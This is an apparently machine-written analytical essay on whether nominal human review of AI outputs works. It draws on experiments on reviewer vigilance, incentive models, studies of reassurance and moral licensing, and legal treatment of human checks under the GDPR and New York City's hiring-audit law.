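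Rare errors are harder for reviewers to catch. Someone who has looked at hundreds of correct outputs has learned that checking is seldom worth the trouble, and has had little practice at recognising a wrong one. Her objections are also less likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer checking an AI tool's readings of scans catches 60 per cent of its errors but wrongly objects to 2 per cent of its correct results. If the tool errs once in a hundred scans, then in 1,000 scans she makes 6 justified objections and about 20 mistaken ones, so about 23 per cent of her objections are justified. If it errs once in a thousand, only about 3 per cent are. A manager who sees that record has a reason to discourage her from objecting at all.

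Reviewers can struggle to catch AI agents' mistakes because agents often do good work and their mistakes can look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many tested the code, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it.

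In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand with 12 regular users of AI, some people said they knowingly stopped checking once a system had proved reliable. Others realised only later that they had stopped. One noticed when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Obvious errors like this can restore a reviewer's attention, but reviewers are most needed for errors that are harder to spot.

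*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports similar results for agents that operate a computer for a user. People who read the agent's step-by-step record missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Mitchell and colleagues conclude from other research that reviewing an agent's output cannot reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise it while it works. This would take far more attention than approving the finished output.

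### Attempts to help reviewers

Attempts to help reviewers with better tools have so far had discouraging results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that spelled out the requirements of a task and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that introduced it would therefore hear from its reviewers that the check had improved, even though their accuracy had not.

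An AI's explanations can make reviewers less accurate. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the AI recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, readable explanation.

Another idea is to have people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, so that they have a view of their own to defend. Some earlier experiments supported this. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Not All Trust is the Same* by asking about 300 people to judge whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the students. People who had to commit to an answer first accepted the wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice at once. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of a first judgment left them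 more open to the AI's view.

Before they saw the advice, these participants were right 67 per cent of the time. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73 per cent, the same as the AI's. The advice therefore made people more accurate, but adding human review did not improve on the AI's accuracy. The participants were not professionals and had nothing at stake, so a hospital might see better results.

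Designers can also take bad options away from the overseer. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people each monitored ten simulated flights of a delivery drone. When the drone met a problem such as bad weather, the screen showed six possible actions, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it considered unsafe, leaving some people with six choices and others with four, two or one. It never removed the correct action on the first nine flights, but the last flight had no correct action, and the drone crashed whatever people did.

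Over the first nine flights, people with one available action decided faster and more accurately than everyone else. Cutting the choices from six to two made no significant difference to accuracy. So performance improved only when the overseer had only one action available, and the improvement came from the AI. After the crash, people with one option felt less responsible for it than the others, less able to have caused it and less knowledgeable about what had gone wrong. They could have rejected the single action, but did so in only about 3 per cent of their decisions.

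The overseer with one option is in much the same position as a doctor who can only sign. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how many AI errors they caught, because the AI made none until a flight that nobody could save. The finding matters for blame because an organisation may name someone as responsible for a result while giving her a job in which she does not feel responsible and so has less reason to check carefully.

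### The price of attention

Paying reviewers to check more carefully becomes expensive as AI improves, according to a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

In the model, the AI errs with probability *p*. The reviewer decides how much effort to make, and more effort makes her more likely to catch an error if there is one. The employer can see whether the final result is correct but not how much effort she made, and pays her based on the result.

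Suppose reading a scan carefully takes effort the doctor values at €3 and catches 60 per cent of errors, while skimming catches none. The hospital pays her a bonus *R* for each correct result. If she skims, the result is still correct whenever the AI is, so careful reading earns her more only when the AI has erred and she notices. Her expected gain from careful reading is 0.6 × *p* × *R*, where *p* is the probability that the AI errs. She reads carefully if this is at least €3, so the bonus must be at least 5/*p* euros.

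| AI error rate | Bonus per correct result | Expected pay per scan | Errors caught per 1,000 scans | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €50 | €48 | 60 | €800 |
| 1% | €500 | €498 | 6 | €83,000 |
| 0.1% | €5,000 | €4,998 | 0.6 | €8.3 million |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. When the AI becomes ten times as reliable, the bonus has to be ten times as large, and the hospital pays it on almost every scan because almost every result is correct. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the hospital has to pay €83,000 per caught error, although the doctor's effort is worth only €500. If a missed bleed costs €20,000, careful reading is well worth the effort, but a hospital that can motivate it only by paying €83,000 will not pay for it.

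Yin and colleagues show that required pay still rises without limit if the employer rewards average accuracy or verifies a random sample of results, though it may rise more slowly. Random checks do not prevent this rise because the AI is nearly always right on the sampled cases too.

Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, says a rational firm can delay adopting the better AI, drop the human and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. If a law or a customer insists on a human, the firm has a fourth option, which is to keep the reviewer but stop paying for her attention. The magazine warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability can create an "illusion of control". In this account, a check becomes nominal because the AI improved, even if nobody intended it and the reviewer is neither lazy nor incompetent.

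The model leaves out much of what motivates professionals. Few doctors receive a bonus per correct scan, and many would read carefully out of conscience. The result also depends on assuming that pay can never fall below zero. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the doctor would have the same reason to read carefully if the hospital could instead fine her €500 for each wrong result. Her expected fines would be €2 a scan, so the hospital would need to pay her only about €5 a scan to cover the fines and her effort. Hospitals do not fine doctors like this, but a doctor who fears a lawsuit or losing her licence faces something similar. Blame can therefore keep a reviewer attentive if she has the means to catch errors and expects missed ones to come to light, but the penalty has to be heavier when errors are rarer.

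Yin and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, in which the employer falsifies the AI's output in a small share of cases and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error corrected. If the hospital alters 5 per cent of results and pays €100 per catch, careful reading earns the doctor an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × €100 = €3 a scan, however reliable the AI is. The scheme works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real cases, which is harder to do when they are taken from the AI's own past mistakes. The hospital must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

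Without such a test, a supervisor may never learn whether her supervision helps. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can remain unsure indefinitely whether it is better than they are, partly because of how they choose to verify its decisions.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that human checks can work comes from a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a software fault in Allegheny County. Hotline workers there decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using administrative records. Workers may depart from the score, but for the highest-risk cases they need a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. It later emerged that the tool had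 been miscalculating some of its inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and examined what the workers had done.

Workers had caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the others. The two rates would have been the same if workers had followed the displayed score blindly. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, which supported the workers' decisions to investigate.

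Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation by mistake, somewhat lower than the 66 per cent they investigated among all the cases it marked this way.

After the tool arrived, the workers investigated 71 per cent of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58 per cent before, so they had not simply ignored it.

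De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, but they point to several that probably helped. Workers heard the call and could open the records the tool drew on, with time to read them. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool also gave no explanation that might have tempted them to skip the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. If not, Allegheny's check could weaken through normal staff turnover.

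The type of error also made it easier to catch, because the fault had corrupted the tool's copy of the facts while the workers could still see the correct version. When a model draws a bad conclusion from correct records, there is no such discrepancy to notice. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. It shows that experienced people with their own source of information can catch a malfunction, but it is less clear whether they can catch a model's errors of judgment.

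### From reviewers to organisations

In its paper, the EDPS argues that organisations wrongly take several things for granted, including that overseers know when to step in, have the authority to do so, and have controls that let them. Allegheny's workers had much of this, but Poland's employment service shows how such assumptions can fail. From 2014 to 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

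The EDPS also warns that organisations may give thorough testing a lower priority because they expect human checks to catch defects. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. According to the EDPS, the system's providers relied on oncologists to catch mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it. This kind of reliance would make a nominal check worse than none. But the EDPS does not show that the providers tested less than they would have without doctors reviewing the recommendations.

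The experiments also cannot show whether nominal oversight leads organisations to take more risk with AI, because the researchers decided how many cases the AI handled and how often it erred. Participants could not give it harder work or cut the budget for testing it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that organisations treat a system as fully automated if its operators rely heavily on its advice. A manager who did this would assume that reviewers catch none of the system's errors, so a token check would give her no reason to take more risk.

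## Does a visible human check make people less careful? Experiments with those who rely on it

Whether a weak check is worse than none depends on how the people around the reviewer react to it. A few experimenters have tested this with AI by giving one group a check, withholding it from another and keeping everything else the same. Others have studied comparable forms of reassurance, such as a company's diversity programme or an adviser's admission of a conflict of interest.

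### People who could correct the algorithm

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Just over half were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants saw a short profile of each high school student, with details such as family background and favourite subject, and made 20 predictions in four blocks of five. Before each block they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person who had done the same task.

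The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They also chose the human estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles on any student. A preference for the model therefore could not reflect better advice. Of the participants, 108 had to use the estimate they received as their prediction, while the other 184 could change it first. Everyone earned more for accurate predictions but got no feedback on their accuracy during the experiment.

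Participants who had to accept the algorithm's estimate chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. They also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average compared with 17.4.

These participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates they received, but they were no more likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60 per cent of the large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as estimates at least 26 percentiles off, and 64 per cent of the smaller ones. When they did adjust a large error, they moved it by less. Similarly, the recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overruled fair advice as readily as discriminatory advice. A likely reason in the Swiss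 case is that large errors arise when a student does much better or worse than the profile suggests, and the participants saw only the profile. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, who did catch wrong scores, could consult the original records.

Under the formula for the three hospitals in the first section, an 11 per cent increase in use would outweigh the benefit of any check that catches less than about 10 per cent of errors. However, participants in this experiment were choosing between two advisers, so greater use of the algorithm only replaced advice from an equally accurate human. They could not decide to hand over more work in total, as a hospital manager can. Sele and Chugunova note that their result agrees with an earlier one by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can make small corrections to it.

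The participants also carried out the check themselves, whereas a manager relies on a check done by someone else. Their confidence may have come from trusting their own judgment, which tells us little about whether they would have trusted a colleague's. Most of them thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Sele and Chugunova could not tell whether these people were unaware that human adjustments had lowered accuracy or were willing to accept some loss of accuracy to keep a human involved.

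### Readers who learned that a human had supervised the AI

*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (*Psychology and Marketing*, September 2026) tested how people respond to someone else's check. In the first of its two experiments, everyone read the same investment report but was told it came from one of four sources: a human, a "black-box" AI, a "glass-box" AI (one whose workings are open to view) or an AI under human supervision. These labels had only small effects on how credible people found the report, and no effect on how they invested. The human-supervised AI had the lowest credibility of the four.

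The second experiment compared five signals that might explain how a report's source affects its credibility. The most important was perceived adequacy of oversight, meaning the reader's inference that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it".

The two studies differ in ways that help to reconcile their results. The Swiss participants knew exactly what the check consisted of, because they did it themselves, and they had some faith in the person responsible. The readers of the investment report saw only a label, so they did not know who had supervised the AI or how carefully. The label may even have made them think that the AI needed watching. The first study also measured which source people chose when they had to pick one, while the second measured how far they believed a report they had already been given. A human check could easily make people more willing to choose an algorithm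 without making them more likely to believe a particular document.

If perceived adequacy is what counts, a vague claim that there is a "human in the loop" may reassure very few people. The doctor who signs off on the scans may reassure more, because everyone can see that she is qualified but not that she spends only a few seconds on each scan. A hospital could make her check look more adequate by publishing her credentials, without raising the share of errors she catches. It is less clear whether this would change anyone's conduct, since the labels in the first experiment did not affect investment.

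Other research gives more support to the idea that human involvement reassures people. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human takes part. People tend to assume that a human can consider their individual circumstances, explain the result, reconsider if they object and answer for mistakes. A nominal reviewer may be unable to do any of this. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) propose in *The Human Black-Box* that people also find a human reassuring because they wrongly think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. A patient who believes she understands how the doctor reached a result has less reason to ask about it.

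In-Mind concludes that even a human whose role is purely symbolic could increase the use of AI and create unwarranted trust in it. This is a reasonable inference from two bodies of research, one on acceptance of AI and one on how often human reviewers fail. It would be stronger if a single experiment had shown people a human check, varied how well it worked and recorded how much they relied on the AI. According to the article, attitudes will probably shift as people become more familiar with AI, so a human check may become less reassuring.

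### Apparent and actual human involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human influences a system's decisions from whether one appears to, two questions that discussions of human oversight often merge. Combining the answers gives four possibilities.

| | A human influences decisions | No human influences decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
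| **No human appears to** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera with no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature can be a real person. The article's example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who listens to a complaint about a pointless rule and then explains that she has no power to make an exception.

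The signing doctor belongs in the same category, and the hospital that openly has no check is a case of full automation. The machine decides in both hospitals and only the appearance differs, so the article isolates what a nominal check adds. It argues that the appearance of a check does harm in two ways. People who want to contest a decision appeal to someone who cannot help them. The public also finds it harder to debate whether a machine should make such decisions, because a person appears to be making them.

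The second harm could reduce the pressure for real safeguards. Patients who think that a doctor decides have little reason to ask how the hospital tests its AI tool. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not develop this point about testing, and their article is conceptual and reports no experiments. They expect companies and public agencies to keep up a human appearance to encourage adoption, because the absence of people puts some users off. They also accept that this appearance may sometimes be useful, since a care robot that feels human may comfort the people it looks after, and a human appearance can ease the move to a new system.

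The article is mostly about people on the receiving end of decisions. Insiders such as the head of radiology may not be fooled.

### Diversity programmes and discrimination claims

Outside AI, psychologists have tested what happens when an organisation has a safeguard that visibly isn't working. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six US experiments on whether having a diversity programme makes white people, and white men in particular, think a company treats minorities or women fairly, regardless of how it actually treats them.

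In the second experiment, 66 white men read about a company that required all its managers to take a training course. Half read that the course was called "Fostering Women's Success", and the rest that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". They then saw a list of 20 men and 20 women who had applied for a job. Each woman had the same credentials as one of the men, but the company shortlisted seven men and three women. Men who had read about the women's course thought the company was fairer to women, and were less inclined to find in favour of women who sued it.

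The other experiments used different programmes and complaints. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, except in the third row, where the scale is 1 to 10.

| Participants | Programme | What they judged | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 white adults | Diversity statement | Company is fair to minorities | 4.63 | 4.33 |
| 66 white men | Training on women's success | Would side with women who sued | 2.57 | 3.23 |
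| 39 white male students | Diversity statement and training | Sex discrimination occurred | 6.85 | 8.53 |
| 61 white men | Award from a magazine for mothers | Women's claim is valid | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 white adults | Diversity statement | Black employee's claim is valid | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 white adults with management experience | Their own company's efforts | Black employee's claim is legitimate | 3.50 | 4.86 |

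The third experiment shows that a diversity programme can lead people to discount evidence of unfair pay even when they have noticed it. The students saw that women earned 81 per cent of what equally qualified men earned. Those who had read about the programme remembered the pay gap just as well as the others, but were less likely to call it discrimination. By analogy, a hospital board that sees a list of missed bleeds might treat them as unlucky exceptions because a doctor had reviewed every scan.

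The last experiment most closely resembles the decisions managers make. Participants listed what their own company did either for diversity or for the environment, then considered a complaint of racial discrimination as if a colleague had made it. Those who had listed diversity efforts rated the events in the complaint as less serious (4.50 compared with 5.50) and were somewhat less willing to support the employee. A manager who takes warnings less seriously will probably also see less need for further safeguards, but the experiment did not measure that.

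These results call for caution because most of the samples were small, several results only barely reached or missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and participants reported what they thought without having to act. The companies without a programme also didn't announce that they lacked one, whereas an organisation with openly absent oversight would. In the last experiment, the managers who wrote about the environment may also have worked for companies with diversity programmes, so the difference came from having the programme in mind.

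The first experiment is more encouraging than the overall argument suggests. Some participants saw the company's promotion figures, which were either equal or favoured white employees. The figures moved the average fairness rating by 1.37 points, from 3.88 to 5.25, while the diversity statement moved it by only 0.30. Among people who saw the unequal figures, the statement's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. If oversight of AI works the same way, a manager who sees that the reviewer catches few planted errors should be much harder to reassure. Kaiser and colleagues similarly recommend that decision makers look at data on hiring and promotion. They also suspect that a diversity programme could make people more vigilant if they assume the company adopted it after being sued.

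The people a safeguard is supposed to protect may also relax. *It's Fair for Us*, a follow-up with three experiments, found that diversity programmes can make it harder for women to detect discrimination against women. In one experiment, the effect was strongest among women with benevolent sexist beliefs, such as the belief that men should cherish and protect women, and weaker among women who rejected them.

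### Disclosure and second opinions

The experiments so far concern people who judge or use a system, but a safeguard can also affect the person it is supposed to restrain. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. People with a better view of the jar advised them, but some of these advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Only some of the estimators knew about this incentive.

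Disclosure is meant to protect estimators by letting them discount the advice. They did discount it, but not enough, and advisers whose incentive was disclosed gave even more biased advice. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel morally licensed to do so because estimators have been warned. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, explains that estimators discount too little because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, even if they know it is worthless.

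An AI supplier or a ward doctor might reason as these advisers did, feeling that a careless result is less of a betrayal if a reviewer will look at everything later. But the same experiment also complicates the comparison with openly absent oversight, because announcing that there is no check is itself a disclosure. If a hospital announces that "no doctor reviews these results", its staff may feel that patients have been warned, and patients may make too little allowance for the warning. Being open about having no check therefore does not guarantee greater care.

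Disclosure can also make people behave better. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* reports that it leads advisers to avoid conflicts of interest, presumably because they would rather have nothing to admit. A hospital that had to announce that it had no human check might likewise introduce one, though not necessarily a good one. Cain also found that people will go out of their way to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Requiring a token signature would be an easy way for the hospital to avoid an embarrassing announcement.

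The effect on advisers has held up fairly well. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both explanations in further experiments. Sunita Sah repeated the part of that work in which advisers recommend house prices, and reported in 2019 that disclosure again made their advice more biased but had little or no effect on the people they advised. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some experiments in the wider literature find perverse effects, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce them. They are sceptical of the more favourable experiments, many of which made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

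Experiments on second opinions come closer to testing a weak check. Advisers gave more biased advice when they knew that their clients could get a second opinion. The bias increased if they knew that the second opinion was poor, and decreased if they knew that it was good and easy to get, partly because they worried that a competent colleague would expose their bad advice. We would expect this pattern if nominal oversight makes people less careful and substantive oversight makes them more careful. It also suggests that a weak check can make people less careful even when they know it is weak, as these advisers did. However, the advisers were individuals who did not run an organisation or decide how much to spend on safety.

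### How strong is moral licensing?

Moral licensing is one of the explanations for what these advisers did, and its average effect is fairly small. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.31, which means the difference between two groups was 0.31 times the typical spread of scores within them. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) reported almost the same figure, 0.319.

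Both estimates may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. They also warned that future studies would need many more participants. An experimenter needs roughly 165 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, but the studies they combined averaged about 81 participants in total. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, point to several large replications that found no effect or a much smaller one. When they corrected the earlier results for publication bias, one method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is practically zero.

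Rotella and colleagues found that licensing depends on being observed, which may explain the disagreement. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the effect was 0.65 when other people were watching and 0.13 when nobody was. This would make licensing largely a matter of reputation. It is hard to know which figure applies to a hospital, because the board announces its check in public, but a ward doctor who stops looking at scans usually does so when nobody is watching.

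Good behaviour can also lead to more good behaviour, which psychologists call consistency. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024) lists studies on when people show licensing and when they show consistency, and concludes that this is not well understood. In one study, good deeds that cost nothing led to licensing while costly ones led to consistency. If the same holds for oversight, a signature that takes a few seconds would be more likely to lead to licensing than a well-paid team of reviewers. But these findings are about individuals and their own good deeds, so the experiments on second opinions are more relevant to organisational licensing than any of these meta-analyses.

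### Blame and the demand for further safeguards

Blame transfer is harder to assess from these experiments. Green argues that human oversight policies let suppliers and public agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do, but does not test this experimentally. In their drone experiment, Faas and colleagues measured only how responsible the overseers felt, not whom an injured bystander would blame.

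The diversity experiments offer some indirect evidence that a formal safeguard can reduce the blame observers place on an organisation, even when they have seen signs that the safeguard failed. Two of them asked men how they would decide a lawsuit against a company, and the men favoured the company more if it had a training course or a magazine award. Some of the ill feeling went to the person who complained. In the fifth experiment, a diversity statement made participants less fond of the Black employee who sued the company. Nobody in these experiments held a post like the signing doctor's, so they cannot show whether she would be blamed instead of the hospital. To find out, researchers could describe the same missed bleed at a hospital with a signing doctor and at one that openly has no check, and ask people how much compensation each hospital should pay.

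None of these experiments measures whether a human check makes managers want fewer other safeguards. The managers in the study by Kaiser and colleagues judged a complaint, and the Swiss participants chose a source of advice. A direct test would give managers a budget to divide between testing an AI tool and using it on more cases. One group would learn that nobody reviews the results, a second that a doctor does, and a third that a doctor does but catches only 5 per cent of errors. If only the second group cut back on testing, the cause would be a false belief about the check. If the third group cut back just as much, managers would be treating the doctor as protection for themselves or as someone they could leave the problem to.

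## How law and regulators treat a formal human check

An organisation may have a legal reason to keep a human reviewer even when its managers know that the reviewer catches almost nothing. Several laws impose duties on organisations that let a machine decide alone, and lift some or all of those duties if a person takes part. Unless someone examines what that person does, the organisation gets the same relief from a signature that takes seconds as from a careful review, at much lower cost. Other laws require human oversight, and a token check is a cheap way to appear to comply.

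### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. An organisation may still make these decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

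Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank that has an employee sign off on each refusal based on a credit score can argue that the article does not apply, and that it therefore needs none of the exceptions and owes none of these safeguards. The rest of the GDPR still applies to the bank.

The EU's data protection authorities warned in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result does not qualify. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements are close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. On this reading, the signing doctor would not take her hospital outside Article 22. But a regulator who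 saw only the hospital's records might not realise that her check was only formal, because every result would carry a doctor's name.

Courts sometimes examine whether a recorded human review was substantive. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts by automated decision. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

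In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company produced an automated score and another employed the people who used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to avoid leaving applicants without an explanation, since the agency would not have owed one and the bank could not have given one without knowing how the score worked.

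The court's test is how much the score influences the outcome rather than who signs the letter, so it is harder for a bank to avoid the law by having a clerk sign. But the court set no threshold, and influence is an imperfect guide to whether a check works. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters and lenders overruled the AI so often that their employer could plausibly say they did not draw strongly on it, yet their review did little to stop the AI from discriminating.

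Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Factors that must be considered include how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Unless they use sensitive data, such as health records, organisations can now make these decisions more freely, provided they inform people, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Both changes should make a token check less attractive, because it is less likely to count as meaningful involvement and organisations give up less by admitting that they have no reviewer, though some companies will presumably still find a token check cheaper than handling appeals.

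### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most useful case because researchers and auditors have counted what employers did under it. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment law traditionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

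These duties apply only if the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limited this phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

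Suppose an employer must have a tool audited because it gives the tool's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35 per cent and experience 25 per cent. A second employer that uses the same tool for the same job, but gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 35 per cent, does not need an audit, although its applicants face the same model with the same biases. Employers also judge for themselves whether they need an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their answer.

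Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, described a loophole in New York City's AI bias audit law in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024). The firm wrote that employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can properly say that the law does not cover them.

*NYC AI Audit Law*, an article by Fleischer-Black for the Cybersecurity Law Report, quotes Paul White, who audits workforce practices. Several of White's clients had been preparing to audit their tools for bias but stopped once the final rules appeared. Their explanation, White said, was that "they had enough substantial human involvement". This account is second-hand and covers only a few companies, but it bears directly on whether a human check makes organisations feel less need for other safeguards. It doesn't establish whether the people involved were a token presence,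 since some may have been experienced recruiters who read every application.

A person may also be involved at only some stages of a decision. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 30 applications, the tool alone has rejected the other 470 applicants, who have no way of knowing that nobody read their applications. K.C. Halm, a lawyer whom Fleischer-Black interviewed, thought that such an employer arguably relies solely on the tool and so needs an audit. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), supports Halm on one point, since it treats screening at any stage as an employment decision.

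### What the missing audits mean

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, they checked the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
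| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice, so the figures do not show that some 95 per cent of employers broke the law or used the loophole. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it prefers not to publish, may send notices by post or email, or may have put the documents where nobody finds them. Of these reasons, only the decision that a tool falls outside the law could rest on a human check, and it could also rest on something else. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied.

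The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The published results do not break down their reasons, so the 23 may include companies that use no such tools. Some employers had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

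Fear of lawsuits is a strong alternative explanation for why employers don't publish audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Fines for violating Local Law 144 every day come to at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could help a claimant win a discrimination case worth much more. An employer whose tool has a low ratio therefore has a reason to withhold its audit, whether or not a human reviews the tool's output.

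The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Publication later increased, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits.

The city was poorly placed to find out more. Its enforcement relied on complaints, and Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council in testimony (2025) that the department had received few. She also said that it had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the task. Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, which may help explain why it received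 so few complaints. The department had reviewed the public audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

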